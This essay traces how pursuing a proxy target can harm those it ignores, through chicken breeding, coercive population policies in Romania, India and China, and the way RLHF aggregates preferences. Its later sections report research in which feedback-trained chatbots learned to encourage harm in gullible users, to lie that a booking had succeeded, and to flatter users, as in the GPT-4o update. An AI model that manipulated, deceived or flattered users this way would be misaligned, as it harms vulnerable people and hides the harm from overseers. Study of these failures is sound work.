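The number of farm chickens and their welfare may have risen together for centuries before they diverged. Farmers pursue cheap meat and eggs because that is what they can sell. The size of the flock is a by-product and has never been the target.

Chickens' bodies changed fairly little for most of this history. Bennett and colleagues measured chicken leg bones from London and found that until 1340 they were about as wide as those of red jungle fowl. The birds then grew larger until 1650 and stayed roughly the same size until 1900. Siegel (2023) says in *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* that chicken meat was a by-product of the egg industry until about a hundred years ago.

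A family that kept a few hens in a yard had to feed them and shut them in at night, and a hen that couldn't walk or fend off disease was of little use to them. So as more families kept hens, more hens probably had food, shelter and a body that worked. This is partly a guess, because nobody recorded how the hens lived and bone width doesn't measure welfare. People also kept chickens for cockfighting, which harmed the cocks.

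In the twentieth century, farmers stopped needing many of the things that had protected the birds. Vitamin D in the feed replaced sunlight. Vaccines and antibiotics let farmers crowd thousands of birds together without losing most of them to disease.

Breeders meanwhile changed the birds. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* dates the start of the modern broiler industry to the "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest, which began in 1945. Breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial hybrids. A meat chicken took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and takes five or six now. At five weeks, breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern bird's weight, compared with about 9% in a line that has not been selectively bred since the 1950s.

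According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, a chicken of a 1957 type weighed 0.90 kg at 56 days and one of a 2005 type weighed 4.20 kg. A tonne of live chicken takes about 1,100 birds at the first weight and 240 at the second, so a breeder who wanted as many chickens as possible would not have bred heavier birds. The number of birds still grew, because people ate so much more chicken.

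The savings on feed are a better guide to what breeders wanted. *Genetic aspects of feed efficiency and reduction of environmental footprint in broilers* reports that over 30 years of selection, a broiler's weight at 35 days rose from 1.40 kg to 2.44 kg, while the feed it ate rose only from 3.22 kg to 3.66 kg. The feed needed per kilogram of bird therefore fell from 2.3 kg to 1.5 kg.

This harmed the birds in other ways. By six weeks, about 26–30% of broilers had defects bad enough to impair their walking, according to *The Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Strategies on Animal Welfare*, and they were probably in pain. Some birds' overtaxed hearts and lungs also leave them short of oxygen and prone to a build-up of fluid in the belly, which can be fatal. Hens bred for laying now produce about 300 eggs a year, up from 200 in the 1960s. As Pasternack explains in *Selective breeding and chicken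 welfare*, the shells use up so much calcium that the hens' bones break easily.

One way to read this history is through Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The strength of a hen's legs and the space she had were always attributes that the farmer's target omitted. In the yard, a farmer couldn't let them fall very far without losing eggs and meat. Drugs, feed and breeding made it possible to profit from birds with weaker legs and less space, and farmers pursuing the same target moved towards the new minimum.

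It would now be expensive for a single farmer to go back to slower-growing birds. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that birds that took 56 days to reach slaughter weight, instead of 34 or 35, would need 27% more feed energy. Breeders have already achieved most of the possible savings, and the birds still have the bodies that made those savings possible. Even at the apparent biological limit, a broiler would be ready only 1.2 days sooner and would need 8% less feed energy.

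Breeders have repaired some of the damage. Pasternack reports that they have selected meat chickens for better legs and feet since about 1990, and that several types of defect have almost disappeared. This doesn't contradict the lameness figures, since a bird can walk badly without any of those defects. But the figures are more than ten years old and may no longer be accurate.

Pasternack also makes a case for cheap chicken. It lets billions of people afford meat and eggs. Raising every bird free-range with plenty of space would take far more land and make both much more expensive. The pursuit of cheap food has improved the lives of many people, but not of the chickens they eat.

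### The Darwinian honeymoon

An argument called the Darwinian honeymoon uses chickens to cast doubt on the common view that the enormous rise in living standards over the past two centuries is a good reason to expect further improvement. Competition favours whatever grows and spreads. At first, the easiest way to grow is often to use existing creatures and give them what they want in return. This period is the honeymoon, and it ends when competition turns up ways of growing that don't require those creatures to be well.

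The argument about humans is that countries and companies have so far needed healthy, skilled and willing people to grow. If AI systems could do most work for less than it costs to support a person, countries and companies would no longer gain a competitive advantage by looking after people. People could then be harmed without anyone wishing it, just as chickens became lame without farmers intending it.

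On this argument, 200 good years are weaker evidence of lasting progress than they seem, because we could see them even if progress were not going to last, but this does not prove that life will get worse. How much weaker the evidence is depends on how long honeymoons usually last. If you start out thinking that lasting progress and a honeymoon are equally likely, and that half of all honeymoons would have ended within 200 years, the good record should move you from even odds to two to one in favour of lasting progress. That still leaves a one in three chance of a honeymoon.

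Humans have far more control over their situation than chickens do. They run the companies and governments that compete, and they can change the rules if competition starts to hurt them. This objection is serious, and the argument's supporters accept that it may prove decisive. But people hold part of their power because others need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replaced them in those roles, people could lose some of their ability to change the rules just when they needed it.

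The origin of farming only partly fits the argument. Population growth seems to have meant worse health there too, but if Diamond is right, it did so from the start, with no early period when growth came with better lives.

Drawing a general lesson from one species is also risky, particularly when people picked that species because its story went badly. Someone who started from pet cats might reach a more hopeful conclusion. Chickens' owners could breed them for a narrow purpose and kill any that didn't serve it, but nobody breeds humans for output, and competition between countries selects much less strictly than a breeding company does. And if early farm chickens also had hard lives, with cockfights and an early death for unwanted males, they may never have had a good period to lose.

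Broilers' legs have improved since 1990 because the people who controlled the breeding decided to address the problem, which suggests that a decline can be partly reversed without giving up the target. If AI systems took over most work, it is unclear whether humans could still make that kind of decision about themselves.

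## Governments that set targets for population

Unlike chickens in a breeding programme, people can object to a population policy, and their reactions are evidence about what they would choose. In the second half of the twentieth century, Romania tried to increase its population, while India and China tried to slow the growth of theirs. All three governments made local officials responsible for meeting targets. People hid from the officials, broke the rules, protested and, in India, voted the government out.

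### Romania's ban on abortion

In 1966 Romania had about 19.1 million people, and women had an average of 1.9 children each. Abortion had been legal on request since 1957 and was the main form of birth control, with about four abortions for every live birth in 1965.

A Romanian government study projected that the country's population would reach only 21.5 million by 2000. Romania would need 29 million to match the 53% growth that the study attributed to developed countries. In *Ceausescu's population policy*, Soare (2013) used party archives to reconstruct what happened next. He could not find the United Nations report that was supposedly the source of the 53%, and he considers the figure unreliable.

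The country's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted more people mainly because he wanted more workers, and later also more soldiers. Specialists at the health ministry suggested limiting abortion, with generous exceptions, and offering birth bonuses, more childcare and longer maternity leave to make raising children easier. At a party meeting that August, a former interior minister complained that it was "as if the state should buy these children". The prime minister warned that the state could not force families to have more children than they wanted. Ceaușescu answered that births were a social problem and had nothing to do with what individuals wanted. Soare concludes that he wanted the largest possible increase in births at the lowest cost to the budget.

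Decree 770, issued that October, banned abortion for most women under 45 with fewer than four children. Exceptions included rape, incest and danger to the woman's life. According to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, the government also placed police in hospitals and taxed childless people over 25 an extra 10 to 20% of their income. It allowed 28 divorces in 1967, down from 26,000 the year before. Births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967.

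Couples then got round Romania's ban with illegal abortions and smuggled contraceptives. *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, by Horga, Gerdts and Potts, gives the average number of children per woman.

| Period | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| Just before the ban | 1.9 |
| 1967–1968 | 3.6 |
| 1970 | 2.9 |
| 1980–1984 | 2.2 |
| 1985–1989 | 2.3 |
| 1990, after repeal | 1.8 |
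| 1993–1994 | 1.4 |

By 1983 registered abortions again outnumbered births, and Ceaușescu complained that only about 9% of the abortions were medically justified. *Family and Population Reproduction During Communism* (Dumănescu and Bolovan, 2022) describes how, since 1974, a prosecutor and an interior ministry official had already been required to attend the medical boards that approved abortions. The government now increased surveillance. From 1985, "demographic command units" made sure that doctors examined women at work for signs of pregnancy, and questioned childless couples about their sex lives. The government also raised the number of children a woman needed to qualify for an abortion to five, and had counties compete for the highest birth rate. Women could still get an illegal abortion for a carton of Kent cigarettes.

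The ban probably raised Romania's population, but by far less than Ceaușescu wanted. Pop-Eleches (2009), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*, estimates that women who spent most of their childbearing years under the ban had about half a child more than they otherwise would have, an increase of 25%. When the ban ended, fertility fell by 30% almost immediately. In 2000, after a decade of low fertility and emigration, Romania had about 22 million people, close to the original projection of 21.5 million. Dumănescu and Bolovan conclude that the policy failed, because fertility ended up close to its level before the ban. But that level is a poor baseline, since fertility might well have kept falling without a ban.

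Many women died as a result of the ban. In 1965, 85 women died from causes related to pregnancy for every 100,000 live births. By 1989 the figure was 169, which *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* describes as the highest recorded in Europe. Unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169 deaths. With more than 300,000 births a year, they killed around 500 women a year. Deaths from other causes related to pregnancy had continued to fall.

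Some parents gave up children they could not support. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites an unofficial estimate that families abandoned or institutionalised 150,000 to 200,000 children during the ban. Romania's orphanages were dirty and had far too few staff. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* lists stunted growth, behavioural problems and poorer cognitive function among the common effects of growing up in institutions where children spend long periods alone.

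Most children born because of the ban grew up in families. Pop-Eleches (2006) found in *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* that, on average, children born just after the ban got more schooling and better jobs than those born just before it. Educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions, so the ban increased the share of children born to them. When he compared children from similar backgrounds, those born after the ban did worse.

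A new government repealed the abortion ban within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989. In 1990 Romanians had 913,973 registered abortions and 314,746 births, and maternal mortality fell by half. These women had lived under the ban and chose differently as soon as they could, which is strong evidence that they had rejected its effects on their own lives. Some may still have wanted Romania to have a larger population if other people had the children.

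### Sterilisation quotas in India

India's population policy of 1976 aimed to reduce the birth rate from about 35 per 1,000 people to 25 by 1984. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had declared a state of emergency in June 1975. She censored the press, and the authorities detained nearly 35,000 people without trial, according to a factsheet from India's Press Information Bureau. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, pushed for mass sterilisation. Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* reports that the World Bank had lent India $66 million for sterilisation programmes and that the United States had made food aid depend on the country's progress in population control.

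During the Emergency, India's government gave officials quotas of people to sterilise. Officials who missed their quotas could lose their salaries or jobs, so they put pressure on people, for example by cutting off irrigation water. In The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025), an 83-year-old woman remembers men in her area hiding in fields and wells when officials came.

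Doctors carried out 8.3 million sterilisations between April 1976 and February 1977, including 6.2 million vasectomies, according to *Male sterilization and violence*. They had sterilised about 1.5 million men the year before. Aiyar (2025), in *The Emergency and politics of the body*, notes that the 1.7 million sterilisations in September 1976 matched the yearly average for the previous decade.

The quotas counted operations, which were only a proxy for births prevented. An official with a quota of 100 men could meet it with young fathers who would each have had two more children, preventing 200 births, or with men in their fifties whose families were complete, preventing almost none. The Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended, received hundreds of complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

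In 1984 the birth rate was still about 34 per 1,000, far above the country's target of 25. The quotas had led to a huge number of operations and a large political backlash.

Indira Gandhi held an election in March 1977 and lost her own seat. Her Congress party fell from the 352 seats it won in 1971 to 154. It won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh and none of the 54 in Bihar, two northern states, but did well in much of the south. The sterilisation campaign had been especially harsh in parts of the north, so the pattern suggests that it lost Congress votes. But voters also had reason to object to censorship and mass detention, and we can't tell from the result how many votes Congress lost over each issue.

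Sterilisations fell below a million the following year. Vasectomy never recovered its popularity, and family planning came to rely mostly on sterilising women. India's fertility fell from about five children per woman in the mid-1970s to 2.0 in the national survey of 2019–21, without another campaign like the one in 1976.

### China's one-child policy

China's policy also began with a projection. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes in *Just One Child* (2008) how Song Jian, a missile guidance expert, applied the mathematics of control systems to population. He calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women there kept having three children each. China's leaders set a ceiling of 1.2 billion for the year 2000 and in 1980 asked couples to have only one child.

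Fertility had already fallen from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979, during a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. That campaign used pressure too, but it allowed couples at least two children. Song reached the figure of four billion by assuming that the decline would stop.

China's government gave local officials birth quotas, and officials who exceeded them could lose a promotion even if they did well in everything else. To meet the quotas, officials fined couples, had women fitted with contraceptive devices after a first birth, and pressed couples with two children to be sterilised. In 1983, doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations and about 14 million abortions.

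Chinese villagers resisted the one-child policy so strongly that from 1984 the government let many rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. Some families hid their children. The 2010 census counted about 13 million people without household registration, which a child normally needs to attend school, and many of them had been born in violation of the policy. In 2007, crowds in Bobai, a county in southern China, attacked government offices after officials seized property from families that owed fines for having too many children.

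Many couples in China who were allowed only one or two children wanted to be sure of a son, and some aborted girls. In 2010 about 118 boys were born there for every 100 girls, while the natural ratio is about 105. The limit on births did nothing to protect daughters, and because each daughter counted towards it, parents who wanted a son had more reason to abort girls. Sex-selective abortion also spread in countries without such a limit, including India, so the policy was not the only cause.

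China's population reached about 1.27 billion in 2000, roughly 65 million over the ceiling. Officials have nevertheless claimed that the country's birth policies prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, reject this figure because most of the decline in fertility came before the one-child rule. They also expect that economic growth would have reduced fertility further without the rule. Thailand's fertility fell from more than five children per woman in 1970 to about two in 1990 without a one-child rule.

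Daniel Goodkind, a demographer, defends a figure of about that size in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017). He uses other countries to estimate how China would have developed without the restrictions, and concludes that all those since the early 1970s, including the earlier campaign, had reduced the population by 360 to 520 million by 2015. The lower figure uses Vietnam as the comparison, and the higher one uses a group of 16 countries that his critics had chosen. Both include the children that the missing people would have had. No country closely resembles China in 1970, so choosing a better comparison is unlikely to settle the dispute.

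China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 7.92 million in 2025. By then the population had shrunk for four years in a row, to about 1.405 billion. The fall in births suggests that the limit had stopped mattering to most couples by 2016, though it may have mattered a great deal in 1983.

China's government now wants more births. In 2025 it introduced a payment of 3,600 yuan a year, about $500, for each child under three. In January 2026 it ended a tax exemption for condoms and other contraceptives, which now carry a 13% sales tax. These measures are mild compared with Decree 770, but the government is again trying to adjust the number of births.

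### Harm from the number and harm from coercion

Most of the suffering in these three countries came from coercion, so their experience doesn't show that changing the birth rate is harmful. A programme in Bangladesh shows that a government or charity can change it by giving people something they want.

From 1977, health workers in about half the villages of Matlab, a rural area, visited women at home and offered them a choice of contraceptives, along with care for mothers and children. The other villages had only the ordinary government services. Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, studied 141 villages and found that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in the villages with home visits. The difference lasted until at least 1996. Women in the villages with home visits were also healthier, their households had more assets, and more of their children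 survived.

Some of those gains must have come from the health care rather than from smaller families, and the organisers didn't assign villages at random. But the programme lowered fertility without leaving women worse off, and nobody had to hide to avoid it. Bangladesh's national programme was less clearly voluntary, because in the 1980s it paid poor people to accept sterilisation.

Romania made a similar change in the 1990s, when the state opened family planning clinics and gave free contraceptives to poorer people. Abortions fell from 163.6 per 1,000 women in 1990 to 10.1 in 2010. Fertility stayed at about 1.3 children per woman for much of that time, so women were keeping their families roughly the same size with far fewer abortions.

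A large change in the number of births can also cause harm by itself. Even if every Romanian woman who gave birth in 1967 had wanted the baby, the country would still have had nearly twice as many babies as the year before, with the same schools and, later, too few homes. In his master's thesis, *Children of the Decree*, Dóczy (2010) separates the effects of this crowding from those of being unwanted and of the change in which women had children. He finds that crowded schools led to higher unemployment among the men who had attended them.

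Crowding affected marriage too. Romanian women typically married men about three years older, but women born just after the ban greatly outnumbered men born three years earlier. Köksal and colleagues found that these women married later than women born just before the ban, and were less likely to marry at all. This was mainly true of women from poorer or less educated families.

Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches (2021), in *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior*, found that the ban increased total crime but did not detect a change in the crime rate per person. There were more crimes because there were more people, who were not noticeably more likely to commit them. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming every later problem on unwanted births.

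The targets still contributed to the coercion. The women in Matlab already wanted contraception, so helping them was enough to reduce the birth rate. Most Romanian couples did not want families as large as Ceaușescu wanted, and he was unwilling to spend enough to change their minds. By 1985 the state was spending half as much on payments to families as on defence, but this came to only 3.61 lei per child per day, enough to buy 43 grams of preserved milk. Because his officials had a fixed target to meet and nothing attractive to offer couples, they could only threaten them.

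The same applies to the people who enforced the quotas. An Indian official who would lose his salary for missing his quota had little reason to ask whether a man had consented, because the quota didn't count consent, and seeking it took time and led to fewer operations. If the government had instead rewarded him for offering contraception to everyone in his district, he could have done his job whatever people decided. A target can therefore lead to coercion even if nobody at the top orders it, and this is more likely the further the target is from what people would choose.

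### The case for caring about numbers

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the size of the population matters a great deal, but that governments should not use coercion to change it. They are worried about the decline that would follow the projected peak in world population. At the current American rate of about 1.6 children per woman, each generation would be roughly a quarter smaller than the one before.

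Much of Spears and Geruso's case is that people benefit from each other. Once somebody discovers a vaccine, everyone can benefit, so a larger population can produce more discoveries without having to divide them as the valley divides its rations. More people can also share fixed costs. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,300 patients today but would have only 1,000 in a world of one billion, so a company would have less reason to develop a drug for it. Spears and Geruso also believe that good lives are worth adding for their own sake, which many philosophers dispute.

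They don't think a smaller population would solve climate change, because even with low birth rates the population will shrink too slowly to make much difference in the decades when emissions most need to fall. They want the population to stabilise, whereas a headcount maximiser would want it to grow without limit. Their argument gives reasons to avoid endless decline, but it is less useful for choosing between, say, a stable population of five billion and one of ten billion.

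Spears and Geruso reject bans on abortion and contraception because people should decide for themselves whether to have children, and because coercion has a poor record of sustaining high birth rates. They would rather make parenthood easier to combine with the other things people want. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this well enough, and that no country with very low lifetime fertility has brought it back to replacement.

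Governments can raise births somewhat by giving people what they want. In a 14-country survey reported in the United Nations Population Fund's *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), 39% of respondents said that money had limited, or would limit, their ability to have the number of children they wanted. Nearly a third said that they or a partner had had an unintended pregnancy. Cheaper housing and childcare could help the first group have more children, while better contraception could help the second have fewer. Helping both groups might raise or lower the birth rate, so a government that has promised to meet a population target has a reason to help only the group whose wishes would bring it closer to that target.

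## Averages that hide the people who lose

Average welfare seems like a better target than headcount because it depends on how people's lives go, but it can rise while a few people lose a great deal. Some common ways of finding out what people want can also lead to choosing an option that lowers average welfare.

Suppose an app with 100 users changes a feature. Ninety-eight users gain 1 unit of welfare each, and two lose 20 each. The total rises by 98 − 40 = 58, so the average rises by 0.58. A manager who sees only the average will keep the new version and won't know that two people are much worse off. The average doesn't settle the moral question of whether small gains to many people can justify a large loss to a few.

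Suppose the company holds a vote between two versions. Ninety users are 1 unit better off under version A than under version B, and the other ten are 20 units worse off. A wins by 90 votes to 10, but average welfare is 1.1 units lower than under B, because (90 − 200) ÷ 100 = −1.1. The average would have revealed this problem, but the company missed it because it counted votes without measuring how much each voter had at stake.

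An average can also rise while nearly everyone loses. In a gamble that Ole Peters uses to criticise economic theory, a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) show in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that average wealth grows by 5% a round while the typical player's wealth shrinks.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. The average is 1.10, but three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the starting wealth. The median player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has about 0.5% of the starting wealth, so £100 has become 52p. About 86% of players have lost money, and only about one in 100 has as much as the average. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few players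 with enormous fortunes pull the average up.

Average welfare can fall during this gamble even though average wealth rises. If a player's welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth, as it was for rations in the valley, heads adds 0.41 to welfare and tails subtracts 0.51, so average welfare falls by about 0.05 a round.

Peters and Gell-Mann think we can ignore welfare here and ask how a player's wealth grows over time. For almost anyone who plays long enough, it shrinks by about 5% a round. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Supplementary Information on “Economists’ Views on the Ergodicity Problem”*, reject Peters's wider attack on expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) connects the two approaches by writing the growth rate as an expected value. Under both approaches, a player with logarithmic welfare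 should refuse this gamble.

### How chatbot training counts preferences

Developers of AI assistants have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people are shown pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

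*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves the richer students a little time but may leave poorer ones unaware that they could afford college.

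Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 3.2 units but loses the vote by 80 to 20. The reward model can't correct for this because it isn't given the users' incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

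Standard preference learning provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all the answers it could face. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. If every pair is equally common in the data, an answer that wins more often must therefore have a higher score.

With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. With three, it can differ from both a majority vote and average welfare. Suppose a group of 60 people and a group of 40 feel differently about answers A, B and C.

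| Answer | Welfare of each of the 60 | Welfare of each of the 40 | Average welfare | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40 and gives the highest average welfare. But B beats C by 100 to 0, which gives B the highest Borda count, so RLHF trains the assistant to give answer B. If the developers had left out C, A would have won.

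The Borda count helps the minority here, since B is better for them than A. So RLHF doesn't always favour the majority, and it can lower the average even when it doesn't. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of this field, also notes that the comparison with voting is imperfect. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas an assistant can give a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

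Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning does rank answers by average welfare when disagreement acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. For example, tired or careless graders may make many mistakes, but these needn't favour any particular answer. The Pell Grant case is different because the people who want to hear about it have a reason to.

No method can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone. Suppose 90 users of an app each gain 1 unit of welfare from version A and vote for it, while 10 users lose welfare and vote against it. With the same vote, average welfare falls by 1.1 units if those 10 lose 20 units each, but rises by 0.8 if they lose 1 each.

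Developers who asked people how strongly they feel would reward exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count can also give voters a reason to lie, because they can sometimes help their favourite by ranking its main rival last.

The researchers also showed how combining feedback can hide disagreement in a real dataset. Some graders had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both kinds of choice.

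They then trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

### How much average welfare can be lost

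Developers can learn something about how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it. Someone with a strong preference will choose the same answer almost every time, while someone who is nearly indifferent will often switch. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average welfare a training method can still lose even with unlimited data.

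Distortion is the highest average welfare any permitted assistant could achieve, divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average welfare they might have had.

In their model, each answer gives each person a welfare between 0 and 1. If answer x gives someone a welfare of u(x) and answer y gives them u(y), they choose x with probability

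1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

If developers don't limit how much training can change the assistant, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number. The table gives some examples.

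| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because when almost everyone picks the answer that is better for them, a slight preference looks much like a strong one.

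An example adapted from their proof shows how this harms a minority. Suppose 19 out of 100 people get a welfare of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 81 get nothing from A and 0.1 from any other answer. If β is 5, the 19 choose A over another answer 99.3% of the time and the 81 do so 38% of the time, so A loses to every other answer with 49.5% of the choices. But A would give an average welfare of 0.19, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. Each person in the minority has ten times as much at stake, but the minority's choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

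Developers usually limit how far RLHF can move an assistant from the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that with such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer C, which the limit prevents the assistant from giving more than very rarely. The assistant must choose between A and B, but their scores depend mostly on how each does against C. A tiny minority loves B and often chooses it over C, so B scores higher, even though A would give far more welfare on average.

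The distortion of RLHF also depends on which pairs of answers developers compare, and it has no upper limit if they select the pairs in certain uneven ways. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare people lose with any current assistant. Distortion also measures only average welfare, so even a method with a distortion of 1 would choose the app's new version, which made two users much worse off.

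### Training on users' ratings

The ten users who voted against version A at least knew it was bad for them. When an assistant learns from its users' ratings, some of them may give high ratings to answers that harm them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even at the time. They trained it to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but some, whom the researchers called "gameable", preferred answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour.

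When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It could also tell them apart when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

Treating the two groups differently was the best way to raise the average rating. Neither the average nor the individual ratings showed the harm, because the people who were worse off had given a thumbs-up, so a company looking for dissatisfied users would not have found them.

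Standard tests didn't detect the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored no worse on toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) than it had before training. Williams and colleagues then mixed safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

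Another attempted fix was to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In one setting, the chatbot couldn't complete a booking, and ordinary training had taught it to lie that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which would be harder for a company to notice.

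No real person took part in these experiments, so they can't show how common gameable users are. The researchers argue that a small minority would be enough. Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in adapted versions of three of the settings and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

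In the therapy setting, larger models were less likely to exploit gameable users (the correlation between size rank and exploitation rank was −0.84), but they were more likely to do so when giving advice on risky actions (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72). Follow-up tests traced the difference to features such as whether the model plays a therapist and whether it has to infer from someone's writing what will please them. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would exploit these users.

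Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the larger models in the therapy setting often earned high ratings with safe answers, for example by improving their tone. The training method may have helped. Williams and colleagues had trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations out of every 160, so one unusual harmful answer could have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several answers to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. But they made half of the users gameable, so they did not retest the finding about a 2% minority. Their largest model was also far smaller than the best current ones.

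### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a brief explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, the model had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. In A/B tests, OpenAI looks at totals and averages of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong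 decision.

OpenAI's launch process had no test specifically for sycophancy. The company had also added a new training signal based on users' ratings. In an early assessment, it said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try new models early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

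This is good evidence that favourable average ratings can miss a serious problem. It is weaker evidence that a minority suffered while most users benefited, because OpenAI did not say how many people the update harmed or who they were. It also did not separate the effect of the new ratings signal from that of the other changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general explanation, in which people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this bias, and training strengthens it in the assistant.

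OpenAI also pointed out that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, and promised more personalisation. This could solve the Pell Grant problem, since a chatbot that knew students' circumstances could mention the grant to those who needed it. But the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained was also personalised, and it used what it knew about gullible users to harm them. Personalisation helps people only if the assistant adapts to something better than their immediate approval.

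### Who loses in practice

More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. The conversations took place during a single week in December 2025, all with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers had another Claude model rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government was spying on them, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user then sent unchanged.

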